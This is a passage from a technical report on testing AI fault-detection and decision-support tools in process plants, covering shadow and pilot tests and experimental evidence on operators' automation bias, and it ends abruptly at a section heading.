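The first days of a shadow test often expose problems that past data did not. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a shadow test of a program that monitors an AI system's output rather than a plant. On the first day, the program gave a false alarm because about ten data sources legitimately repeated the same kind of star rating. The alarm would have recurred daily. The developers corrected the rule that same day, and the program then ran for 26 days without an alarm.

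The 26 days count because they all came after the correction. An owner who changes the tool halfway through a shadow test should start the count again. Even then, 26 days without a false alarm rule out only a false-alarm rate above about one day in nine. They also give no information about missed faults unless faults occurred during that time.

Shadow mode therefore measures false alarms much faster than missed faults. With the 2,000 machines, four weeks would produce about 160 false alarms, enough for a good estimate of the rate. Only eight faults would occur in that time, and collecting 30 faults would take 15 weeks.

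Inspecting unflagged machines is an impractical way to find missed faults. In an average week, the detector misses 0.1 faults among about 1,958 unflagged machines, so technicians would have to open almost 20,000 machines, on average, to find one. It is more practical to wait until faults cause breakdowns or are found during planned maintenance, and then check whether the tool had given a warning. The owner should keep counting missed faults for some months after the shadow period, because a damaged bearing can take that long to fail.

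*SECUREVENT* (2026), a design for monitoring computer security, recommends comparing alerts with incident tickets before letting the software respond to anything. In a plant, the equivalent records are work orders and the operators' log. An engineer should also inspect a random sample of the alerts, since many will match no record. If an alert points to a real danger, the engineer should report it in the normal way and note that the test influenced what happened.

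This stage provides evidence that owners can't easily collect later, though they may want to skip it to start benefiting from the tool at once. Once operators act on a warning, nobody can be sure whether it was right. If an operator cuts steam use after the tool predicts a pressure dip, and the pressure holds, either the cut worked or no dip was coming. In shadow mode, operators don't act on the tool's warnings, so they can check whether the predicted dip occurs.

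### Limited live use

In the last test, people act on the tool's advice, but only in a small part of the plant. The owner might start with one unit and one kind of alert, and leave all existing alarms and trips in place. The Australian Cyber Security Centre advises setting a minimum performance level, below which the plant returns to its non-AI systems.

*From Noisy Telemetry to Actionable Warnings* (2026) gives figures for a live test of this kind, in a data centre rather than a plant. The tool predicted failures among more than 10,000 graphics processors. Each alert led to costly work, such as moving computing jobs to other machines and inspecting the hardware. The developers therefore set the alert threshold to maximise the share of alerts that were correct, while still catching a minimum share of failures. The software also kept only the first alert for each machine in any 48-hour period.

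In one month, the tool gave 50 alerts and engineers confirmed 40 of them. With so few alerts, the true share of correct ones could be anywhere from about 67% to 89%. Either figure is far better than 4.5%, and a crew could easily follow up 50 alerts a month. But a high threshold makes the tool miss more failures, and a count of confirmed alerts can't show how many.

The plant's owner should record what staff did and found, when each alert came, and how long the response took. The response times show whether the crew can keep up when the tool covers more machines.

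### The Port Arthur pilot as a test report

The pilot of Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant at TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery is one of the better-documented live tests in a process plant. It began in October 2024 on the delayed coking unit, which heats heavy oil until it breaks down into lighter products and solid coke. Thomas Klein, a process control specialist at the refinery, presented the results at a Honeywell user conference in 2026. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery* (2026) describes four uses:

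| Use | Start | Reported result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting dips in steam pressure | May 2025 | Warnings 10–18 minutes earlier; operators acted on at least two | Closed after a year |
| Predicting when the coke drums need switching | July 2025 | 75% accuracy | Dropped |
| Predicting when the heater tubes need spalling (removal of coke) | July 2025 | About 75% accuracy | Described as having strong potential |
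| Guidance on alarms, drawn from past events | January 2026 | Covers more than 300 tags (named signals in the control system); refinery experts approved the guidance | Still under evaluation |

A dip in steam pressure can trip a compressor and shut down the unit, which then has to burn off gas. With enough warning from the steam predictions, operators can cut the steam supply to less important equipment first. Control Global does not report whether the refinery kept using the predictions after closing this part of the pilot.

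Dropping the drum predictions is a good sign, because it shows that a use could fail the pilot. Drum switching also depends on conditions the model did not cover. The same 75% accuracy was apparently good enough for spalling, where the model updates its prediction every two hours over a cycle of 28 to 30 days. A supervisor planning a job weeks ahead can tolerate errors that would make the predictions useless to an operator about to switch a drum.

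The published lead times differ. In November 2025, Honeywell (2025) announced that the tool had forecast five events at Port Arthur, an average of 12 minutes before the alarm. Oil & Gas Journal's *TotalEnergies Port Arthur complex expands use of AI-assisted technology* (2025) repeats this average in its text, but its summary says "up to 12 minutes", which would mean a shorter average. When Honeywell (2026) launched the product the following March, it gave an average of 5 to 10 minutes for the whole pilot phase, which also included Chevron.

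These figures can all be right because they cover different sites and periods. The later figure of 10 to 18 minutes is harder to interpret because Control Global describes it as an improvement on "before", which could mean the existing alarm or an earlier version of the model. The article also gives an average gain of about 18 minutes, which would fit a range of 10 to 18 minutes for individual warnings only if nearly all of them were at the top of that range.

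An average lead time can also look adequate even when some warnings came too late. Control Global's *Honeywell's predictive AI proves itself at TotalEnergies* (2025) gives the target as 10 to 15 minutes and reports that the steam predictions could benefit from 15 to 25. Lead times of 20, 18, 14, 5 and 3 minutes average 12, which is within that target, but the last two might leave no time to cut steam use. The shortest lead time would therefore be more informative than the average.

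The accuracy figures are even less clear. According to the 2026 article, the accuracy of the steam predictions "increased by 85%". This could mean that accuracy rose to 85%, that it rose by 85% of its starting value (for example, from 45% to 83%), or that it rose by 85 percentage points from a starting value of 15% or less. Even an accuracy of 85% would need a definition, because if pressure dips take up 1% of the time, a tool that never predicts one is right 99% of the time.

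The 75% for spalling must come from few separate events. The tool had gone through only one spalling by November 2025, and at one every four weeks, there could have been at most about a dozen by Klein's talk. The tool updates its prediction every two hours, which gives about 350 predictions per cycle, but predictions within a cycle are not independent.

The five forecast dips are also hard to judge because the total number of dips is missing. If only five occurred, the tool caught them all, though its true miss rate could still be as high as 45%. If ten occurred, it missed half. Operators acted on at least two alerts, so they trusted the tool enough to use it and had time to respond, but the unit might not have tripped even if they had done nothing.

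Everything published about the pilot comes from Honeywell or from TotalEnergies staff speaking at Honeywell's conferences. Klein was candid about some limits and warned that the tool is "not plug-and-play and needs support". But none of the five accounts gives:

- the number of false alarms
- the number of pressure dips that came without a warning
- the shortest lead time
- the definition of accuracy for any of the uses
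- the number of alerts that operators saw but did not act on
- the number of compressor trips before and during the pilot

The refinery could probably work out most of these from its own records, since its control system stores the steam pressure and the alarms. A company thinking of buying the product should ask Honeywell for a list of every steam alert and pressure dip during the pilot, with the time of each and how the operators responded.

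## How operators go wrong with automated advice

Even a tool that passes its tests will sometimes miss a fault or name the wrong cause. Plant owners usually count on the operator to notice these errors, but in experiments people often fail to.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated aid's output instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to an omission error, in which the operator misses a fault because the aid did not report it, or a commission error, in which the operator follows the aid's wrong advice. For example, if the cooling-water valve sticks, an operator who gets no alert and never looks at the water flow makes an omission error. An operator who accepts the aid's incorrect diagnosis that the water supply is too warm, and sends someone to check the cooling tower, makes a commission error. Complacency means monitoring the plant or checking the aid's output less than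 the task requires, and it can cause either kind of error.

### The AutoCAMS experiments

Much of the evidence comes from AutoCAMS, a simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Its subsystems automatically control cabin conditions such as oxygen, pressure and temperature until a valve leaks or blocks or a sensor fails. An automated aid then sounds an alarm, names the fault and, in most versions, recommends a repair. Participants can check the diagnosis against tank levels, gas flows and trend graphs, but they have to click to see each reading, which disappears after ten seconds. The software therefore records which readings each person opened. Participants also have to write down a reading every minute and respond to a signal at random times, so they can't give the aid their full attention.

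In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008) tested 23 engineering students. The students first practised diagnosing faults by hand, then trained with a diagnostic aid. All were warned that the aid could fail and told to cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid also missed two of the ten faults in training. The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the last.

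At the first unreported fault, 80% of the students who had only been warned missed it, compared with 18.2% of those who had experienced misses in training. These percentages probably represent eight of ten people and two of eleven, so the true rates are very uncertain, but the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. At the second unreported fault, the miss rate among the students who had only been warned fell to 22.2%, apparently because they had learned more from one real failure than from the warning.

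Experiencing missed faults did not make the students more careful with diagnoses. The aid misdiagnosed the last fault, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair it recommended, with little difference between the two groups. On the first nine faults, students had opened an average of 60% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnosis. Those who later caught the wrong diagnosis had opened 89%, and those who followed it had opened 49%.

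Bahner and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training. Participants who saw these errors checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor the system more closely between alarms. People seem to treat the alarm and the diagnosis as separate tools and become more careful only with the one that has failed.

### The effect of one earlier failure

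*Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) studied how 88 students responded to wrong diagnoses from an automated aid. The aid gave 5 or 20 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one at the end. Half of the students had also seen it give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. The table shows how many students followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier wrong diagnosis | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
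|---|---|---|---|
| No | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| Yes | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

A longer run of correct diagnoses did not clearly make people more careless, although 20 diagnoses is a short run compared with months of plant operation. The earlier failure had a clearer effect, but only 11 people made the error, so the size of its benefit is uncertain.

A single early failure also sharply reduced the students' trust in the aid, which recovered only after about 20 correct diagnoses. Their checking did not decline as their trust recovered. Over the whole session, students who had seen the failure opened 97.4% of the readings needed to verify each correct diagnosis, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. A plant owner who only asks operators how much they trust a tool would miss this lasting difference.

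The 20.4% is much lower than the 74% in the 2008 experiment. The students in the later experiment had to pass a manual diagnosis test before taking part, and they checked far more of the evidence. Neither figure is a fixed human error rate that a plant owner could use in a risk assessment.

### Why looking is not checking

Of the 11 students who followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, six had not opened all the readings they needed to see that the aid was wrong, but the other five had. When the experimenters questioned these five immediately afterwards, four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three of them said that the nitrogen flow had been normal, although it was much too low. The fifth knew that the readings contradicted the aid but could not clearly explain why he had followed it. Of the 77 students who rejected the wrong diagnosis, only four had trouble recalling the readings.

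To check a diagnosis, an operator has to work out what a reading should be if the diagnosis is right, then compare that with the actual reading. After the system has made many correct diagnoses, operators may keep opening the readings out of habit but stop comparing them with the values they should expect.

This can easily happen with the stuck valve. Suppose the aid attributes the fault to warm supply water, but the flow meter reads 40 tonnes an hour when the control loop has commanded about 70. The gap proves that the aid's explanation is incomplete or wrong. But 40 tonnes an hour is also the normal flow, so an operator who checks the reading without first working out what it should be will see nothing unusual.

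A plant's software can record that an operator opened the trend charts before accepting a recommendation, but not whether they compared the values. A log showing that operators opened the charts every time is therefore weak evidence that the human check works.

### Wrong advice, missing advice and training

*Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared the effects of wrong advice and no advice. Participants used an aid in a process control simulation until they depended on it. The aid then unexpectedly failed, giving some participants wrong advice and others none. Losing the advice made participants slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced their accuracy much more.

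Wrong advice can do more harm than no advice, probably because it gives operators a reason to stop looking for the cause. Without advice, they know they have to find it themselves. A tool that reports an unknown cause when its evidence is weak may therefore do less harm than one that always names its best guess.

Another experiment tested which failures people should experience in training. Researchers trained 45 people for three and a half hours on a simulated process with an automatic repair system. For some the system was fully reliable, for others it sometimes misdiagnosed faults, and for the rest it sometimes missed them. A week later, all 45 faced both a missed fault and a wrong diagnosis. The wrong diagnosis caused many more errors, and people who had trained with missed faults were very likely to accept it.

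This agrees with the AutoCAMS results. Training should include both missed faults and wrong diagnoses, but if there is time for only one, wrong diagnoses are the better choice. For example, an instructor could have the tool report a blocked pipe when the real fault is a stuck valve, and let the trainee order the wrong repair.

Trainees also need to find out when the aid has failed. Bahner and colleagues asked students to write down every fault they noticed, then told them after each 20-minute unit how well they had done. Without this feedback, a trainee who overlooked a fault the aid hadn't reported would think the aid had worked perfectly. The experiments don't show how long the benefit lasts. One week is short compared with the time between training sessions in a plant, so plant owners should repeat the exercise and record whether operators still catch the aid's errors.

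### What correct advice is worth

These errors have to be weighed against the benefits of correct advice. In the experiment by Wickens and colleagues, such advice made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced participants' workload.

In another AutoCAMS experiment, 32 students began the session without the aid and correctly identified 92% of faults at the first attempt. With the aid, they identified more than 98%, and did so faster. Practice explains some of this gain, because they reached 96% when they worked without the aid again at the end.

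Each of these students worked one session by day and one at night after more than 20 hours awake. In each student's second session, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis. Seven of the 16 students who saw it by day followed it, but only one of the 16 who saw it at night did. The tired students checked more of the evidence, perhaps because they knew they were tired. They also rated the work as more demanding and responded more slowly to the random signals. One night in a laboratory is very different from a week of night shifts, so the result does not show that tired operators are safer.

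Whether an aid improves diagnosis overall depends on how often it is right, how often operators follow its errors and how well they would do alone. Suppose operators are right 98% of the time when the aid is right. Suppose also that when the aid is wrong, they follow it in either 74% or 20% of cases, as in the two AutoCAMS experiments, and otherwise do as well as they would alone. The table shows how often the aid must be right for operators to do as well with it as without it.

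| Operators' accuracy without the aid | Break-even if they follow 74% of wrong diagnoses | Break-even if they follow 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 92% | 75% |
| 60% | 54% | 24% |

An aid is therefore most useful for faults that operators find hard. For easy faults, an aid that is right 85% of the time would lower the accuracy of operators who accept most of its wrong diagnoses. These figures count every wrong diagnosis equally, so a plant owner should look separately at errors that could injure someone.

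Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared three aids in AutoCAMS. The first only named the fault, the second also listed the actions to take, and the third carried them out once the participant approved. All three improved performance and reduced workload. Complacency and automation bias did not depend on how much the aid did, but participants who had used the most automated aid had trouble when they had to manage faults by hand again.

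Manzey and colleagues also summarise an experiment with pilots that had a different result. One aid identified only where ice was on the aircraft, and another also recommended a response. Both helped when they were right. When they were wrong, pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended a response did more harm. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, Wickens (2021) compares this pattern to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. A plant owner who moves from a tool that only diagnoses faults to one that also recommends actions should therefore retest how often operators catch the tool's errors.

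### Decision support in a simulated control room

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) tested a decision-support system in a more realistic setting, the control room of a simulated formaldehyde plant with 80 alarms. The 48 volunteers were mostly students, many of them studying for a master's in chemical engineering. Twenty-three of the volunteers worked with on-screen procedures, and the other 25 used the decision-support system.

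The system uses a network of probabilities, built largely from physical equations, to identify the fault and predict the next ten minutes. It then recommends the action with the lowest expected cost. In the first scenario, the automatic control of a tank's nitrogen supply failed and the pressure fell. The network recommended setting the flow by hand to between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by trial and error in simulation, narrowed this to 5.6. If the second model's value falls outside the network's range, the system discards it and shows the range.

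The second scenario required switching to a backup nitrogen supply. In the third, a control failure in the heat recovery section needed a field worker, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime. Average times were shorter with the system, by the amounts shown in the table.

| Scenario | Time to first action | Time to the main corrective action |
|---|---|---|
| Nitrogen control failure | 61% shorter | 24% shorter (could be chance) |
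| Nitrogen supply failure | 76% shorter | 57% shorter |
| Heat recovery failure | 38% shorter (could be chance) | 14% shorter (could be chance) |

Overall performance was better with the system in the two nitrogen scenarios but no different in the third, which was the most complex.

During each scenario, the experimenters asked participants about the plant's current state and what would happen next, and those who used the system scored lower than those without it. In a questionnaire afterwards, the two groups rated their own awareness about the same, so those who used the system may not have noticed that they knew less. Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that these participants relied on the system's advice, while those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better.

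The evidence for the lower workload reported in the abstract is weak. The overall workload score did not differ significantly between the groups, and only one of its six components, frustration, was clearly lower with the system. Heart rates were also lower, but that difference was borderline.

The experiment measured the benefit of the advice but did not test deliberately wrong diagnoses. Lower awareness would probably matter most when a diagnosis is wrong, because an operator who has not followed the state of the plant is less likely to notice that a recommendation doesn't fit.

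### Ignoring good advice

Operators can also rely on a tool too little. Researchers call this disuse, and according to *Trusting the Tool* (2026), false alarms are often the cause. Slides published by the National Academies call it the "cry wolf" effect, in which people ignore an aid or switch it off. (LLMs can also ignore good advice, as they did with many of the specialist model's corrections.)

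A crew could quickly stop trusting a useful detector. In the example of 2,000 monitored machines, only 4.5% of the alerts were real, so there is a 40% chance that a crew's first 20 alerts will all be false. The crew may then reasonably conclude that the tool doesn't work, but the next alert is still as likely to be real as the first was, and may still be worth an inspection.

Bahner and colleagues describe a distinction between compliance, which is acting when a warning sounds, and reliance, which is taking no precautions when there is no warning. False alarms mainly give people a reason to comply less, while missed faults mainly give them a reason to rely less. Researchers still disagree about whether compliance and reliance are independent. If they aren't, frequent false alarms could also make operators doubt the tool when it gives no warning.

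Operators' reactions to alarms make it harder to choose an alarm threshold. A low threshold catches more faults, but some of that benefit is lost if the crew stops responding. People take alerts seriously when the threshold is high, but they may mistake the long silences between alerts for proof that the plant is healthy. Wickens and colleagues note that, in alerting systems, false alarms have caused more problems than missed warnings. For diagnostic advice, a wrong answer did more harm than no answer. Both results are reasons not to let a tool guess too freely.

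Disuse needs different evidence from over-reliance. The aids in the experiments by Bahner and Reichenbach missed or misdiagnosed faults but did not give false alarms, so the experiments can't show how many false alarms operators will tolerate. A plant owner can measure this tolerance by recording each month what share of alerts operators investigate and how quickly they do it. Trust surveys are a poor substitute because, according to the National Academies slides, trust often correlates only weakly with what people do.

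A high rejection rate can mean disuse or an unreliable tool. To tell which, the owner has to check later whether most of the rejected advice was correct.

### Professionals and advice from AI

The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in both novices and experts, mainly when several tasks competed for their attention. It concluded that simple practice does not eliminate it.

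The clearest recent figures come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build the radiologists' confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

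| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced radiologists lost almost half their accuracy in rating mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. However, the suggestions did not come from a real tool, and rating a mammogram is partly a matter of judgement. A plant operator can often check a diagnosis against a second gauge, which should make some errors easier to catch.

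Two other medical experiments also suggest that beginners are more vulnerable. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, wrong AI feedback on X-ray examinations reduced accuracy by 9.6 percentage points among students and 4.8 points among all participants. Correct feedback raised accuracy by about 13 points, both among students and overall. *Diagnostic accuracy of otitis media with and without a fictitious AI support* tested physicians and medical students on ear infections. Automation bias was strongest among the students and fell with experience, as did the tendency to keep a wrong diagnosis when the AI was right.

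Training may help outside medicine too. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the United States Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. The two groups differ in many ways besides training, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference training caused.

There is little evidence on how professional plant operators use advice from an LLM. In nuclear power, where operators regularly practise on simulators, researchers have developed AI diagnostic models but paid less attention to how operators use the results. The nearest evidence again comes from medicine. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* cites a randomised study in which physicians using an LLM showed significant automation bias, even when the LLM was wrong.

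Unlike the AutoCAMS aid, LLMs usually explain their diagnoses. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's output is easy compared with doing the task alone. An operator needs only seconds to check a statement that the two level gauges should agree, but a long account of slowing reactions and rising steam use, like the one o1-preview wrote for a fault it had misdiagnosed, is hard to check during an upset.

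The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment on a simpler task, in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. An operator who can accept a recommendation with one click but must fill in a form to reject it faces the same incentive to leave errors uncorrected.

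### How far results from students carry over

The students in the AutoCAMS experiments had only a few hours of practice. Experienced operators know how their plant normally behaves and may recognise that a diagnosis makes no sense. They are also responsible for real equipment and for colleagues in the field, which should make them more careful. Operators would therefore probably follow fewer wrong diagnoses than the students did.

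Other differences, however, suggest that operators may check the advice less than the students did. The students expected faults because one occurred about every seven minutes in the 2008 test. The experimenters had also told them to check the aid. In a plant, hours or days can pass without a serious fault. An operator may also have dozens of alarms to deal with when the advice arrives, and much less time to check it.

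The direction of the main results probably carries over to plant operators, so wrong advice should do more harm than missing advice, and experiencing a failure should work better than a warning. Confident wrong advice also misled the radiologists, which supports the first finding for professionals. The percentages do not carry over, because they varied from about 20% to 75% even among similar students using the same simulation. A plant owner who wants a figure for its own operators has to put wrong advice into simulator exercises and count how often the operators follow it.

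Operators are unlikely to get enough experience of wrong diagnoses from normal work. Suppose a tool diagnoses one serious fault a week and is right 95% of the time. On average, it will give one wrong diagnosis every 20 weeks, and if four crews share the shifts equally, each crew will see one every 80 weeks. Many operators would work with the tool for more than a year before it first gave them a wrong diagnosis, and this could happen during a dangerous upset.

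## Arranging a human check that can catch errors

Operators rarely see a tool's errors in normal work, so a plant owner has to design the human check to catch them. An "approve" button lets the operator stop a wrong recommendation, but the operator needs more than the tool's own account of the fault to recognise one.

### What an effective check needs

A check can catch an error only if the operator has:

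- **Independent evidence.** Suppose the tool blames warm cooling water because a faulty sensor in the supply line reads 8°C too high. The trend chart for that sensor repeats the error, but a field worker with a handheld thermometer can find it.
- **Enough time.** The operator has to finish checking while there is still time to act.
- **Competence.** The operator has to know what the readings should be if the diagnosis is right.
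- **Authority to refuse.** The operator can reject the advice without asking a manager, and isn't punished if a reasonable refusal turns out to be wrong.
- **A safe default.** If nobody answers, the software does something that engineers chose in advance.

Organisations can unintentionally weaken operators' authority to refuse a recommendation. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, a philosophical review by Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), warns that people may stop challenging a system if the organisation's rules make every challenge burdensome. It also cites experiments in which people made fewer errors when they had to answer for the accuracy of their decisions. A plant owner should therefore judge operators on whether their decisions were sound, not on how quickly they clear the tool's recommendations.

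An operator's silence should never count as approval. If the tool recommends opening a bypass and the operator doesn't answer within two minutes, the software could call a second operator and then start a prepared feed cut. It could instead do nothing by default, but that is a poor choice if the plant is heading for a trip.

### Why approving from the tool's summary fails

Suppose the cooling-water valve sticks on a hot day. The tool's summary lists warm supply water and a rising reactor temperature, and the tool recommends starting another cooling-tower fan. Both observations are true, but the summary leaves out the water flow, which would have exposed the stuck valve. An operator who sees only the summary has no reason to object to the recommendation.

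A summary can also contain the right numbers without making the problem obvious. In Alhazmi's test, the LLM left a product far off target because the summary listed the target and the measured value but not the difference between them. A person approving the LLM's decision from the same summary would have had to notice the difference that the LLM missed.

Adding a second reviewer helps little if both see the same summary. Suppose the summary omits the decisive reading for 40% of wrong recommendations, and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors that the available readings reveal. One reviewer then catches 48% of the wrong recommendations, and two can catch at most 60%.

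| Check | Wrong recommendations caught |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, summary only | 60% × 80% = 48% |
| Two reviewers working separately, same summary | 60% × 96% = 58% |
| One reviewer who also examines the live readings | 80% |

Emerson's *Industrial AI Is Improving Operator Decision‑Making Without Taking Control* (2026) describes an adviser that shows the supporting evidence for its answers. An operator can use this evidence to confirm that a manual gives the quoted limit, but can't use it to find a contrary reading that the software never retrieved. The approval screen should therefore show the main readings for the affected equipment, which engineers should choose in advance, whatever the tool recommends.

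### Matching the check to the action

An operator can't check every recommendation equally thoroughly, so the owner can sort them by how much harm a mistake would cause, whether someone can undo it and how much time there is. The table gives a starting point.

| Recommendation | If it is wrong | Can someone undo it? | Time available | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add a pump to the next inspection round | A few minutes' wasted work | Yes | Days | None |
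| Cut the feed from 90 to 80 tonnes an hour | Some lost production | Yes, from the control room | Minutes | One operator |
| Open the bypass around the cooling-water valve | Lost time while the reactor heats up | Yes, but a field worker has to close it | Minutes | One operator and a field reading |
| Drain an unexpected liquid from a drum | Possible fire and deaths | No | Minutes to hours | A field reading and a second person |
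| Raise an alarm limit permanently | Later faults go unnoticed | Yes, if somebody notices | Days | An engineer's review |

The more harm an action could do and the harder it is to reverse, the stronger the check should be. If there isn't time for the full check, the operator should not weaken it but instead take a smaller action that needs less checking, such as cutting the feed while a field worker examines the valve.

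At Toledo, the field workers drained the mix drum believing it held treating solution. A rule against draining an unexpected liquid until someone has identified it would have required a check of that belief. The radar gauge or a density measurement could have provided the evidence.

Some commands are easy to reverse although their effects are not. When GPT-5 nano lowered the level setpoint of a leaking drum in the test by Vyas and Mercangöz, an operator could have restored the setpoint in seconds, but that would not have put the lost liquid back. The owner should sort actions by how hard their effects are to reverse.

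### A time budget for a 12-minute warning

In the stuck-valve example, the operator has twelve minutes between the alarm and the trip. Suppose they need one minute to notice the alarm, three to verify the cause and two to decide to open the manual bypass. A field worker then needs five minutes to reach the bypass.

| Step | Finished, if steps follow one another | Finished, if the field worker leaves after one minute |
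|---|---|---|
| Notice the alarm | Minute 1 | Minute 1 |
| Verify the cause | Minute 4 | Minute 4 |
| Decide | Minute 6 | Minute 6 |
| Reach the valve | Minute 11 | Minute 6 |
| Time left before the trip | 1 minute | 6 minutes |

The first plan leaves one minute, which is too short. If the reactor takes five minutes to stop heating after the bypass opens, as it did after the feed cut in the earlier example, the plant trips. In the second plan, the field worker arrives just as the operator decides, and the temperature stops rising with about a minute to spare. The operator should send someone early only if it is safe to approach the equipment.

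The tool's delay also uses some of the available time. If the operator waits four minutes for a recommendation before starting to verify, the decision comes at minute 9 and the plant trips, even though the field worker is already at the valve. If the operator starts diagnosing the fault at minute 1, the recommendation arrives at minute 4, in time for the operator to compare it with their own diagnosis.

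This budget covers one warning at a time. Each takes six minutes of the operator's attention, so ten an hour would leave no time for anything else.

The time available also differs greatly between faults. The table gives times for four faults in Vyas and Mercangöz's simulated acetone plant, measured from the start of each fault with nobody intervening. The detection times come from separate tests.

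| Fault | Detected after | Plant stops after | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed reflux pump (returns liquid to the column) | 2 minutes | 7 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Loss of condenser cooling | 1.5 minutes | 13 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Hydrogen vent gradually losing capacity | 8.5 minutes | 2 hours 48 minutes | 2 hours 39 minutes |
| Reactor pressure sensor reading too low | 1 minute | 3 hours 8 minutes | 3 hours 7 minutes |

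A six-minute human check is too slow for the pump, so the spare pump should start automatically. There is time to call an engineer for the vent and the sensor. If condenser cooling is lost, none of the single actions the researchers evaluated could save the plant, so the check should be used to arrange a controlled shutdown within about twelve minutes.

### Designs that prompt operators to check

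Operators don't always use the contrary evidence in front of them. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a flight simulator study in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine during a fire. Other cockpit indicators contradicted the instruction, but 75% of the pilots followed it. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same error.

Several interface designs try to make people think before they accept advice. The time costs below are rough estimates for the stuck valve.

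| Design | What it could look like | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for the operator's diagnosis first | The operator chooses between valve, pipe and water supply before seeing the tool's answer | About a minute |
| Show evidence against the leading cause | "Warm water does not explain a flow of 40 tonnes an hour at a 70% valve command" | Seconds to read, plus engineering work beforehand |
| List rival causes | Stuck valve, blocked pipe or low water pressure, with a reading that would separate them | Up to three minutes for each cause checked |
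| State uncertainty | "Stuck valve: 60%" | Seconds |
| Allow "cause unknown" | The tool shows the abnormal readings but names no cause | A full diagnosis by hand |

The best evidence for asking people to think first comes from an online experiment, *To Trust or to Think* (2021). The analysis covered 199 people, who looked at pictures of meals, chose the ingredient that most affected each meal's carbohydrate content and picked a replacement. A simulated AI suggested answers, a quarter of which were wrong.

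Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. In one version, they also saw a confidence figure when the AI was unsure. Other participants had to either give their own answer first, click to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. The table shows what happened when the AI was wrong.

| Interface | Chose the right ingredient | Followed the AI's wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
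| No AI | 49% | – |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 64% |
| Own answer first, on request or after a wait | 27% | 48% |

Making people pause reduced the harm from wrong advice, but when the advice was wrong they still did much worse than people without AI. Over all the questions, both groups with AI got 56–57% right, compared with 42% for people without it. These figures imply that the pauses reduced accuracy by roughly five percentage points when the AI was right, which cancelled most of the benefit.

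The experiment found no clear difference between the three kinds of pause, so it doesn't show that asking for a diagnosis first is better than a short wait. Adding the confidence figure to an explanation wasn't clearly better than giving the explanation alone. On the full task, the pauses clearly helped only participants who enjoyed demanding thinking. When the AI was wrong, the pauses raised these participants' success rate from 2% to 11%. The other participants' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance.

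The participants were choosing ingredients, which is very different from running a plant, and they had nothing like a second gauge to consult. A plant owner should test the designs in simulator exercises, with both right and wrong advice, and measure how long decisions take. Until then, asking for the operator's diagnosis first makes the most sense while the tool is still calculating, because the operator would otherwise be waiting.

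There is better evidence that a list of rival causes would contain the right one. Vyas and Mercangöz compared three diagnosis methods on their 20 scenarios. The top-ranked cause was correct in 14, 15 or 18 scenarios, depending on the method, but the top three causes always included a true fault. Half of the scenarios had two or three faults, and naming any one of them counted as correct, so the test was easier than finding every fault. The test also didn't involve operators, who might still pick the wrong cause from the list.

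A list of possible causes is more useful when the tool also includes a reading that would distinguish between them. For example, if the water pressure before the valve is normal, the supply is probably fine, and a field worker can then check whether the valve has moved. Without such guidance, checking three causes for three minutes each would take nine of the twelve minutes.

The AutoCAMS experiments showed that operators can open the right reading without comparing it with what they should expect. Showing them evidence against the leading cause addresses this weakness. Jovchevski and colleagues discuss a related design that warns users when the system may be unreliable. Software that runs separately from the tool should supply the contrary evidence, for example by calculating the expected flow from the valve command. If the tool selects this evidence itself, it may leave out the same reading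 that it ignored in its diagnosis.

A confidence figure is useful only if it matches the tool's record. About 60% of the diagnoses that the tool gives with 60% confidence should prove correct. The break-even figures in the previous section also suggest that the tool should answer "unknown" if its diagnosis has less than a 54% chance of being right, assuming that operators are right 60% of the time without advice and follow 74% of wrong diagnoses.

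Jovchevski and colleagues also favour software that prompts users with questions, such as which other causes could explain the readings. They accept that the method doesn't suit decisions that people must make within seconds, and that compulsory questions can become another formality. A maintenance planner has time for such questions, but an operator with twelve minutes can probably answer only one.

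### The Borouge plan

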